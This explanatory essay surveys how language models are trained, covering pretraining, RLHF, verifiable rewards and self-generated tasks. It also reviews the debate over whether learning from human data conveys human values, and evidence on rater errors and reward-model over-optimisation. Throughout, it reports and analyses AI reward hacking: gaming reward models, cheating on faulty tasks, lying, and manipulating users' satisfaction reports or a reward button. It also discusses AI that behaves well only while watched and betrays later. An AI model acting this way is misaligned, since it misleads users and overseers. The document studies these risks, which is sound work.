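The researchers gave the system only one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Their best model with 7 billion weights began from a version of Alibaba's Qwen model specialised in code. Its average score on standard tests of coding and mathematics rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6.

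That comparison somewhat favours the method, because the two models had different starting points. When Zhao and colleagues started from the same general Qwen model as the rival, their system scored about 46.8, below the rival's 48.6. Starting from Llama, a model made by Meta, it scored 19.2, while training on human-selected mathematics problems gave 20.5. The result is still striking for a system that was given no outside problems, but it doesn't show that self-made tasks are generally better than human ones.

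Pretraining also made a difference. The code-specialised Qwen model began 3.6 points behind the general one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. The "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to the reinforcement learning stage.

At that stage, the rewards depend on correct answers, suitable difficulty and proper formatting. As with AlphaZero, the signal neither comes from humans nor carries values. Zhao and colleagues report that the Llama-based version occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment", and they call for training that takes safety into account. The rewards would not have discouraged such reasoning if the answer after it was correct.

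### How much training uses each signal?

Neither OpenAI nor its main competitors publish how they divide the training of their leading models between human data and automatic rewards. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as "not a complete writeup of our entire training stack".

Published research gives some idea of the scale that automatic checking allows. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) report that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, began with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. The models that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison had human-selected training sets of 2,000 to 484,000 problems, and a model can attempt each problem many times.

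AlphaProof is a specialised system, so its ratio can't be applied to a general chatbot. The answer would also depend on what one counts. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on ten trillion words, collects 100,000 human comparisons and then runs ten million automatically graded attempts. Humans wrote nearly all of the text, but a program made 99% of the judgements. Neither figure measures how much the 100,000 comparisons affected whether the model flatters its users.

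Silver and Sutton include a chart of how much of the field's effort and computing has gone into reinforcement learning over the years, but they describe it as a sketch, and it isn't based on measurements. Public evidence indicates that verifiable rewards have become a major part of training for mathematics and code, but their share of all training is unknown.

### The case for learning from experience

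David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, expect AI systems to learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. They object to RLHF mainly because it relies on what they call human prejudgement. For example, an expert decides whether a health assistant's advice is good before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. An expert scoring AlphaGo's moves one at a time might well have marked down move 37, but AlphaGo's reward for winning the game didn't depend on an expert's opinion.

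Silver and Sutton also argue that a system trained on experts' answers a thousand years ago might have explained the physical world in religious terms, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. People got beyond each view by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton think an AI system would have to do the same.

They therefore want "grounded" rewards, which come from what actually happens. A language tutor could be rewarded based on exam results, and a system working on climate change based on measurements of carbon dioxide. Grounded rewards can also come from people, and in one of their examples a person reports whether a cake tasted good. An expert who judges the recipe in advance also gives a signal that comes from a human and carries human values, but without having tasted the cake.

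So the signal can still carry human values when a model learns from experience. With exam results or carbon dioxide, people's values affect the choice of what to measure, and the measurement then provides the training signal. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users guide that choice. If someone asks to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps into one reward. The user's reported satisfaction would then be used to adjust the network. If the user kept complaining of exhaustion, for instance, steps might come to count for less and sleep for more. A small amount of human feedback could thus direct a large amount of automatic learning.

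Silver and Sutton admit that people would have fewer chances to step in when a system acts on its own for long periods, and that systems may be harder to understand if they move away from human ways of thinking. One advantage, they say, is that people could correct a bad reward as they went along. If a system set out to make as many paperclips as possible, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people adjust the goals they set for each other, and concede that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

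Byrnes replies in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful future AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents that have more in common with MuZero than with today's language models. He strongly disagrees that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he predicts that alignment failures that look manageable in language models will return, because programmers write reward functions in code rather than natural language.

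The point about code applies less well to Silver and Sutton's proposal, because their reward would come from a trained network that takes user feedback into account. But the network would still depend on reported satisfaction, which a fitness assistant might raise as easily by praising its users as by improving their health. The paperclip example has a similar weakness, because it assumes that people notice the problem in time and that the system hasn't learned to keep them from noticing. Silver and Sutton show how a reward based on experience could include human preferences, but not that a system trained on it would pursue what its users want rather than just reports of satisfaction that it can influence.

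### The signals side by side

| Stage | Signal | Who or what produces it | Human-derived? | Value-laden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | The next word | Mostly people, who wrote the text for other purposes | Yes, mostly | Partly: it records values of every kind and favours none |
| Imitating demonstrations | A reply to copy | Experts, or a stronger model | Yes, or at one remove | Depends on the prompt |
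| RLHF | A choice between two answers | Raters, then a reward model that predicts their choices | Yes | Yes, apart from purely factual comparisons |
| AI feedback with written principles | A model's criticism or choice | An AI grader applying a text that people wrote | Indirectly | Yes |
| Verifiable rewards | Whether an answer or program passes a check | A program, usually with questions and answers from people | The tasks are, the check is not | Hardly |
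| Self-generated tasks | Whether an answer is correct and a task is suitably hard | A program that runs code | No, though the model first learned from human text | No |

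## Does learning from human data solve the problem of writing values down?

Developers train language models on human text and human choices partly because nobody has managed to write down everything that people want. Before such models existed, many people who worried about advanced AI saw this as a central obstacle. A good language model now usually interprets a request as the user meant it, so some people conclude that learning from human data largely removes the obstacle. Others reply that a system can learn what people value without being guided by it.

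### What a wish leaves out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated the problem in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. The device keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. In his example, the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept instructions in English, so the user shows it a photograph of her and sets it to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, away from the centre.

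The device changes the odds of different futures. Suppose firefighters carrying her 20 metres away is 1,000 times as likely as an explosion throwing her 100 metres. If the user's setting makes the device accept the 100-metre future 10,000 times as readily as the 20-metre one, the explosion becomes ten times as likely as the rescue. With a strong enough preference for distance, the device will favour even a very unlikely future if it moves her far enough.

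The user could forbid futures that scatter the building over a wide area, but then the mother might fall from a window and break her neck. The device also has a Regret Button and avoids futures in which the user presses it. In the story, a burning beam kills the user before they can press the button.

These patches fail because the user cares about much more than distance. The user wants the mother alive, uninjured and preferably not traumatised. The user would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but probably not the death of a neighbour. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He described human values as complex in a technical sense, meaning that the shortest program that could reproduce all of a person's judgements would be finite but long.

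The story does not require so strong a conclusion. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that safety depends mainly on an AI's motivation to reject harmful actions, and that this motivation needn't be especially human-like. A rescuer that refused to injure anyone and stopped when told to could do without an opinion about the dog. Someone would still have to convey to it what counts as an injury, which is a smaller task of the same kind.

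An alternative to writing values down is to let a program learn them. Soares and Fallenstein, in *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, compared this to recognising cats. Writing a rule that identifies cats in photographs is implausibly hard, but a program can learn to do it from examples. They thought a system might learn human intentions similarly, though they expected the examples to leave gaps. If people label many scenes of happy humans "good" and many scenes of suffering humans "bad", the simplest rule that fits may be that anything human-shaped that looks happy is good. A system that followed this rule might build smiling mechanical dolls.

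Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a system that could notice ambiguities in its examples and ask about them. If all the happy figures in the data were real people standing in a breeze, the system could not tell from the data whether either fact mattered. It would need to ask whether the figures had to be real people, and it should be able to work out that the breeze was less important.

They also warned that a system could work out its designers' intentions and still not pursue them. Similarly, people have learned that sex evolved because it leads to reproduction, but they still use contraception.

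Representing human values, reporting them and acting on them are easy to confuse. A system *represents* human values if it contains enough information to predict what people want or approve of. It *reports* them if it answers accurately when asked about them. It *acts on* them if they guide what it does, including when nobody is checking. A skilled swindler knows a victim's values in detail but doesn't act on them. A language model could likewise answer every question in an ethics exam correctly and then, while running someone's business, do things it had said were wrong.

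### Can labelled examples teach "good"?

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), criticised a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted to train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. More intelligent machines would then use the result as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness penalised them. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine was unlikely to make a mistake that any human could avoid.

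Yudkowsky answered with a story about the US Army, though he had never been able to trace it to a source. In the story, researchers trained a neural network to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest. It got all 100 new test photographs right, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

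The network's rule fitted all its examples, and so did the rule the researchers wanted. Usually, an enormous number of rules fit. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible black-and-white images of 2 × 2 pixels, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Labelling ten of the images still leaves 2⁶ = 64 ways to sort the rest. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images of 256 × 256 pixels, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to that power. Labels can't narrow this down to one rule. Which rule is learned depends on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some rules rather than others that fit the examples equally well.

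Yudkowsky thinks people overlook the problem because their own values decide the unfamiliar cases for them. A microscopic smiley face seems to Hibbard an obviously wrong example of a smile because he doesn't want a galaxy full of them. But someone sorting paintings might well say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. New technology also raises questions that the people labelling the examples never had to consider. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether switching off a patient's life support is murder.

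Yudkowsky added that even a perfect definition of a human smile would not be enough. A weak machine could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work well. A much more powerful one could fix people's faces into permanent smiles. The machine would have learned exactly the category its designers specified, but they would have chosen the wrong category to reward.

He used the term "magical categories" for simple words, such as "good", that people expect to supply everything an AI needs. As a comparison, he asked why nobody programmed a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. He wrote that people in the 1950s had thought AI might be that simple, and that it had turned out not to be.

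### What the chess case shows

The writer Zack Davis later objected that this is basically how AlphaZero learns from self-play. In 2008 nobody could be sure that a network trained on such games would cope with new opponents, but AlphaZero did. Davis suggested that if examples can also teach "good", or a much better approximation of it than people expected in 2008, the dangers of AI may be different from those Yudkowsky described. Davis did not claim that this made AI safe.

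Another participant replied that AlphaGo had relied heavily on tree search and that its successors had learned through self-play, so neither was a plain network trained on won and lost games. Someone then pointed out that AlphaGo's policy network had played strongly without search. That network had learned from self-play as well as from human games, but the defender of Yudkowsky's argument conceded that a network could probably learn to play decent chess from examples alone. Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer, which plays without searching, supports the concession, though it learned from scores that Stockfish had produced by searching.

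Davis was right that the chess comparison had aged badly. The counting argument also applies to chess, since there are vastly more ways to sort positions into won and lost than any collection of games could rule out. Neural networks still learned to sort them well, so a huge number of possible rules isn't enough by itself to show that a network will fail to learn "good".

Winning at chess has an exact definition, but "good" does not. If AlphaZero's network misjudges an unfamiliar position, the program can play on and use the rules to determine who wins. It did this in millions of games without needing a person to judge the result. When a model answers an unfamiliar moral question, somebody has to judge the answer, and people who agreed about every earlier case may disagree about this one.

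Go and chess networks have played badly in positions unlike those they trained on, even though winning is exactly defined in both games. If a network's learned concept of "good" is wrong in a similarly unfamiliar situation, there may be no final result, such as a lost game, to reveal the mistake.

AlphaZero's programmers wrote the search that uses the network's evaluation to choose moves. AlphaZero's success shows that a network can represent a subtle category, but not that a network which represents "good" will act on that representation.

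The defender of Yudkowsky's argument also discussed which values a system would have to learn. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that an AI could become very good at predicting what people approve of, but that this would include things they approved of because they had been bribed or deceived. By "good" he meant something closer to what people would want if they knew the facts and had time to reflect. The defender accepted that language models had learned many human concepts surprisingly well, but thought they were nowhere near learning this one. The defender thought a more modest plan looked better than it had in 2008, in which developers could teach a model a concept such as "being helpful" well enough for it to help supervise more capable systems.

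In 2024, another critic of *Magical Categories* asked a language model about the microscopic smiley faces, and it rejected them. Someone objected that a model trained to earn high ratings would give that answer whatever its goal was. The reply was that the model must then have learned what people would rate highly, which is a complicated human category. Both points can be true, because the objection is about what guides the model's actions and the reply is about what the model represents.

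### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 should change how hard people think the problem is. Barnett divided the problem into two parts: producing a function that can judge how good any outcome is about as well as an ordinary person can, and getting an AI to care about maximising that function. Barnett believed that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had described both as hard, and that GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the first.

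Barnett's evidence was that GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what he meant rather than what he literally said. In a 2017 talk, Soares had used the story of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom as a fairly realistic picture of AI. Mickey tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like that.

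Barnett's argument depends on the difference between understanding values and reporting them. An AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 would tell anyone who asked whether an outcome was good or bad, so he thought people could soon use a successor as the function they had been unable to write. He said explicitly that he was not claiming GPT-4 cared about human values.

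The order in which these abilities arrived also matters, because if language had come last, people would have had little time to use a model's understanding to make other systems safer. Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to use language this well before it could match humans in general scientific ability. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence.

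Barnett's critics said that he had misread the older arguments. In a note added to his essay in 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that the Outcome Pump was meant to show how much information has to get into the system's goals, not that a superintelligence would fail to predict human values. This reply has some merit, but *Magical Categories* had called the real problem "one of communication", of conveying the boundaries of categories such as "good", and Barnett could fairly say that GPT-4 was progress on that problem. He also pointed out that the Outcome Pump essay was about the judgements a person would actually make, so it was unfair to demand an idealised version of human values now.

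Yudkowsky also objected that nobody can simply connect such a function to an AI. The function needs some physical form, such as a person who presses a button when an outcome is good. An AI that experimented with the button might find that drugging the person, or building a robot to press it, worked just as well.

Bensinger made a more general argument in *Why would we expect the first thing to be so hard*. If a system has false beliefs about bridges, the bridges it designs fall down, and whatever made it reason badly about bridges will probably cause trouble in other subjects too. Training for almost any kind of competence therefore tends to correct false beliefs. But indifference to human welfare doesn't make a system worse at predicting the orbits of planets, so training it to predict orbits won't correct that indifference, and someone has to target its preferences directly.

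Developers try to train systems on human preferences directly, using demonstrations, human comparisons and written principles. Bensinger's argument explains why such training is necessary, but doesn't show that it fails. Whether it fails depends on what the system learns from it.

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Nate Soares was pessimistic about learning values from human data. He thought that convincing answers to moral questions mostly showed that a model could predict what humans would say or wanted to hear. He expected AI systems to end up pursuing things that had merely coincided with reward during training, much as evolution gave humans a taste for frozen but not melted ice cream.

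In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares added that an AI would easily predict what people wanted, but its aims would match those wishes in the narrow conditions of training and diverge from them as its abilities and surroundings changed. Tests beforehand might not reveal this, just as a man's good behaviour as the pretend dictator of a small town, where the neighbours can still remove him, does not show how he would behave with an army.

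Barnett restated his position a year later. He recalled that around 2015, people commonly imagined that programmers would give an AI a goal, perhaps as a mathematical formula, and that the AI would follow it so literally that the result would be disastrous. Language models instead usually carry out instructions roughly as the user intended.

This version concerns what models do as well as what they report, so the objection that models only predict people's answers is weaker against it. A model that books the flight its user had in mind has acted on the user's wishes. But the evidence comes mostly from situations in which training had also rewarded doing what the user wished. It is less useful for predicting how a much more capable system would behave when the user's wishes differed from what training had rewarded, which is the case that worries Soares.

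Judging an outcome is also different from searching for the outcome that gets the best judgement. Suppose a model judges 999 plans in 1,000 correctly but wrongly gives one harmful plan a perfect score. It will almost always judge a randomly picked plan correctly, but a program that searches all 1,000 for the highest score may well choose the harmful one. The Outcome Pump fails this way, and a function that judges as well as an average person might too. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* makes the related objection that the language models of 2023 could not evaluate the plans of a superintelligent system.

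### Imitation and reinforcement

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose were more optimistic in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, where they estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argued that AI systems easily learn human values from human data, and that developers have far more control over a neural network than parents have over a child. Developers choose everything the network sees, can inspect and change every weight, and can repeat an experiment from the same starting point. Pope and Belrose also expected gradient descent to remove any secret plan to harm people, because the parts of the network that supported the plan could do more useful work.

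Pope had already argued that a trained AI is unlikely to have an alien mind. According to a summary of *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he accepts that many kinds of mind are possible but expects AI systems to be clustered near human minds, partly because they learn mostly from text that humans wrote. Reward models also suggest that values are fairly easy to learn, because developers often make them by adding a small component to a language model that has already learned most of what it needs to judge outputs.

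Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), did not try to refute this for systems trained like the language models of the time. He found much of the optimism and some of the pessimism about them plausible. His main complaint was that Pope and Belrose did not limit their conclusions to such systems, although some researchers were trying to build powerful AI in quite different ways.

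He also argued that an RLHF reward model approximates the preferences of adults, including something like an adult's sense of humour, but not the inborn drives that helped produce those preferences, such as whatever makes a baby laugh. Pope and Belrose had taken comfort from the relative simplicity of human drives, but Byrnes found this little comfort when nobody knew what the simple solution was.

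Belrose replied that their arguments applied wherever developers could adjust a network's internal connections directly, even if future AI did not resemble a language model. If a system kept learning while it worked, developers could include that learning in their experiments.

Sam Marks, an AI researcher who joined the same discussion, agreed with Pope and Belrose that AI systems should be able to imitate human value judgements without much difficulty, but he worried about what they would learn to pursue. Suppose a person presses a thumbs-up button whenever, and only when, a model has made them happy. The training data can't show whether the model should aim to make people happy or to get the button pressed. Both goals may be equally simple for a model with enough knowledge of the world. This is the same problem as with the clouds and the tanks, except that here the model may be fully able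 to tell the two apart.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes explained why he nevertheless thought the good behaviour of language models was mostly genuine. In pretraining, seeing a word directly makes a model more likely to produce that word in a similar context. A person who sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream but joins it only if they want some, whereas a pretrained model needs no such motive to imitate. When people in its training text are kind, it tends to produce kind text, and kindness in human writing usually has no hidden aim.

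He estimated that about 99% of the explanation for a language model's competent behaviour lies in imitation. To illustrate the idea, he made up probabilities for a model's success at a difficult mathematical proof:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After RLHF or AI feedback | 1% |
| After verifiable rewards | 30% |

Pretraining raises the chance by 47 orders of magnitude and the later stages raise it by about two and a half, so pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. That scale is a poor guide to safety, because a rise of about two and a half orders of magnitude, such as from 0.1% to 30%, turns something the model hardly ever does into something it does often. A harmful habit could become common in the same way.

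Byrnes described RLHF as a "gentle thumb on the scale". It makes some behaviour learned in pretraining more common, while the penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps unusual behaviour rare. The mathematics of RLHF resembles the Outcome Pump's, because both multiply the starting odds of each possibility by a factor that depends on its score. If the factor is mild, the result stays close to what people might have written, but a very strong factor makes the highest-scoring output the most likely, even if the starting model would almost never have produced it.

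He then divided a model's possible behaviour into three kinds: good behaviour that lasts, good behaviour that would turn into betrayal if an opportunity arose, and behaviour that is openly bad or incoherent. Suppose pretraining leaves these at 60%, 2% and 38%. RLHF removes most of the third kind, but raters can't distinguish the first two, so the first is still 30 times as common as the second.

Training with verifiable rewards reinforces whatever behaviour earns reward. If treacherous patterns were slightly better at earning it, and each round of training raised their odds by 5%, they would become as common as lasting good behaviour after about 70 rounds. If the checks caught dishonest attempts and gave them no reward, those odds would fall instead.

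Byrnes expected the harmful effect to dominate, although he accepted that better training could reduce it. He relied on a general argument about reinforcement learning and on users' reports that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones. Some of the newer models' training had used faulty tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and developers can correct such faults. His division of behaviour was a sketch without measurements, so it gives a reason to look for erosion as developers use more reinforcement learning, but not an estimate of how much there will be.

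Byrnes was much more pessimistic about a future AI that learned entirely through reinforcement, without imitating human text. He thought it would treat human kindness as information about how people behave, which it could use to help or to manipulate them. He did not think a reward model trained on human judgements would solve this. A language model trained too hard to maximise a reward model's scores may just repeat one word, which is harmless, but Byrnes argued that a more powerful learning algorithm could produce a capable agent with strange aims.

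*Alignment is Proven Tractable* takes a position between the optimists and Byrnes. It treats language models as evidence that people can make progress on giving a machine values, but calls the results brittle, because people can get round them with deliberate tricks and they sometimes fail even without tricks. It also points out that a model which forgets everything at the end of a conversation is the easiest case, because its values only have to hold for a short time.

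### Would a trustworthy mind have to be written by hand?

Soares mainly wanted people to stop making AI more powerful and to look for another route to a good future. His fallback was to make AI a science again. Researchers would show that they understood a trained network by writing small programs by hand that did parts of the same work. In a 2026 essay, Davis described a similar ideal, in which people who deeply understood intelligence and human values would know what every part of the brain does and could write "code that accomplishes the same work in pure form". This would bring back one attraction of old-fashioned AI, since a person could read the program and see why it did what it did.

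One commenter said that this ideal ignored the main lesson of deep learning, and gave the example of a robot asked to fetch a jug of milk from the fridge downstairs. Even perfect problem-solving rules would be useless to the robot until something had turned its raw camera image into symbols for stairs, fridge and jug. The commenter thought people could not write rules to do this, and that rule-based AI had therefore failed in principle rather than for lack of effort.

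The commenter's other example was office software. Windows and Microsoft Office together contain about 400 million lines of code, while the typesetting program TeX needs only a tiny fraction of that. TeX can be compact because its users have to learn its rules. Word needs more code because it must handle whatever people might do with a sheet of paper. According to the commenter, a mind must handle even more. The only short description of a language model would be its training procedure, which produces a vast collection of facts and special cases that nobody could compress into readable code.

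The commenter also noted that the smallest GPT models have about as many weights as Windows and Office have lines of code, and doubted that this was an accident. This is weak evidence because lines of code and weights are not comparable units. The broader point fits Yudkowsky's claim about values. If the shortest program that reproduced a person's judgements would be very long, writing it in a programming language would not make it easy to understand. MYCIN could display the rule it was using, but it had only about 500 rules and covered one subject.

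Another participant answered that Word supports the opposite conclusion, because people wrote it using standard components found in many other programs, and a programmer can change one part without understanding all the rest. Nobody can build or edit a large language model that way. Somebody else mentioned that researchers had found clean mathematical structure inside language models, such as in how they handle the days of the week, though most of the network remained a mess. The same person found the commenter's view hardly reassuring, because if nobody can understand such a system in detail, nobody can be confident about trusting one that is more intelligent than people.

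The commenter accepted that guarantees would have to be looser than Davis wanted. Engineers can calculate where a rocket will be at a given moment, but for a trained AI they might at best show that training reliably ends somewhere in an acceptable region.

Byrnes's own research aims at something in between. He expects a future AI to learn nearly everything it knows, but wants people to write its reward function in readable code. His model is the human brain, where he thinks the inborn drives behind compassion and the wish to follow norms would take dozens or hundreds of lines of code. Nobody yet knows what that code should contain. An adult's values would still be far too complicated to write down, because they grow out of those drives and a lifetime of experience.

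## How reliable is training on human judgements?

The choices that developers collect from raters contain mistakes. The harm these mistakes do depends on how many there are and on whether different raters make the same ones.

Suppose people compare pairs of answers to factual questions, and each rater picks the correct answer 70% of the time. If three raters judge independently and the majority decides, the verdict is right 78.4% of the time. This is the chance that all three are right (0.7³ = 34.3%) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%). With five raters, the majority is right 84% of the time, and with 25 it is right 98% of the time.

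Now suppose every rater prefers the wrong answer on 10% of the questions, perhaps because it sounds more confident. Extra raters help only with the other 90%, so the majority can be right on at most 90% of the questions. The raters are unanimous on the 10% they get wrong, which makes those answers look especially trustworthy.

Agreement rates are therefore a poor guide to mistakes that raters share. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI study of the method, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their raters carefully and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The raters agreed with the researchers about which of two summaries was better 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Those figures show a lot of disagreement, some of which could be averaged out by using more raters, but they can't show which mistakes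 everyone made.

### Do networks average out mistakes?

Neural networks can learn from labels that are mostly wrong if the errors are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled image, they added 100 with random labels. One random label in ten is right by luck, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, and each of the nine wrong digits received about ten. A network trained on this data still recognised more than 90% of new digits. The errors pulled the weights in different directions and roughly cancelled out, so the network could learn from the small surplus of correct labels.

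The network needed more correct labels when a larger share of the labels were random. It took about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 with 50 random labels for each.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain networks, given enough data, can approach the best possible accuracy despite errors in the labels. The result holds if the errors are spread evenly over *K* categories and the probability of noise is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 90% for ten digits and 50% for a choice between two answers.

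Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* applies this research to the debate about AI risk. The pessimist, Doomimir, argues that because raters will make mistakes, training will favour a system that models the rating process over one that wants what the raters wanted. The optimist, Simplicia, cites the MNIST result that a network can learn despite 20 noisy labels for every correct one, and asks why biased ratings wouldn't just make an AI slightly worse instead of deadly.

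Yudkowsky had already given the standard reply in a list of reasons for pessimism. He argued that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback learns the errors too.

Random and systematic errors in human ratings affect a reward model differently, even if 20% of the ratings are wrong in both cases. When the errors are random, they contain no pattern for the model to learn. But the errors might all fall on answers with impressive but invented citations, which nobody had time to check. The simplest rule that fits those ratings includes "citations are good, real or not", and more data of the same kind would only reinforce that rule.

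Rolnick and colleagues tested errors with some structure. They gave each digit its own most common wrong label, then made that label more and more frequent. Accuracy held up until the wrong label was about as common as the right one, and then fell sharply. A bias that misleads only a minority of raters need not change which label the network ranks first, but where most raters are wrong, the network should learn their mistake. The errors in these experiments depended only on which digit an image showed, not on the particular image. A rater who is swayed by a confident tone, however, makes an error that depends on the answer itself, and a language model can change its answers to produce more of these errors.

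Readers who joined the dispute also argued about an OpenAI experiment that trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes. One reader estimated from the published graphs that a typical strong model repeated about 70% of the weak model's mistakes on language tasks. Others objected that the strong model would have got some of those questions wrong anyway, and that larger models repeated fewer of the mistakes. The experiment gives some support to each side, because the strong models did learn errors from the weak model, but greater ability didn't make the problem worse.

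The label-noise results don't settle what happens with human ratings, because they leave out the errors that worried Yudkowsky. For example, raters may all believe the same falsehood. And because they usually score an answer within minutes of reading it, they may approve advice whose harm appears only years later, as happened with leaded petrol.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Training adds errors even when the raters are right, because the reward model predicts their judgements imperfectly. A language model trained hard enough against a reward model will learn to give answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this over-optimisation and often cite Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

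*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the effect with a language model that has only three possible answers. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model is also swayed by something irrelevant and likes the worst answer best. If it scores them at 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, the usual RLHF objective, with its penalty for drifting from the starting model, gives these results:

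| | Before training | Strong penalty (*β* = 0.1) | Weak penalty (*β* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 49% | 78% | 14% |
| Mediocre answer | 49% | 13% | 0% |
| Bad answer | 2% | 9% | 86% |
| Average reward score | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Average true quality | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

Before training, the reward model looks useful because it scores the good answer above the mediocre one and the bad answer rarely appears. Moderate training improves the answers. With the weaker penalty, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers collapses.

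Stiennon and colleagues saw this happen with real raters. They collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train language models. The method worked well at first. Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-weight model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. The researchers also trained a series of models against an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker penalties. As the penalty weakened, raters liked the summaries more at first, then less. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. Some of the most heavily optimised summaries contained the phrase "pls halp" and rows of question marks.

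The same study also found that its larger reward model was more biased towards long summaries than the human raters were. When someone had improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Measuring such curves with human raters is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels, optimised language models against the smaller reward models, and checked the results with the gold model.

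They used reinforcement learning and also a simpler method, best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For best-of-*n*, the true score followed this formula closely:

true score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have drifted from what the model would normally produce, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. For example, if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Beyond that, picking from more answers makes the result worse. The researchers worked out the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve.

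Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit. The drift penalty acted like stopping the training early and did not produce better answers for the same amount of drift. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

### What later work changed

Developers can also adjust a language model directly, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred answers in their data more likely and the rejected ones less likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4 to judge the answers.

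Errors in a reward model don't always make true quality rise and then fall during training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model which scored every answer three points too high would be inaccurate but harmless, because it would still rank the answers correctly. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality could instead rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The effect depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the kinds of answer that training can easily produce more of.

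One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the model changes, so that the reward model learns about the new answers. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this with small models, using a larger model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, and it shrank most when each new reward model was trained on all the comparisons collected so far. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

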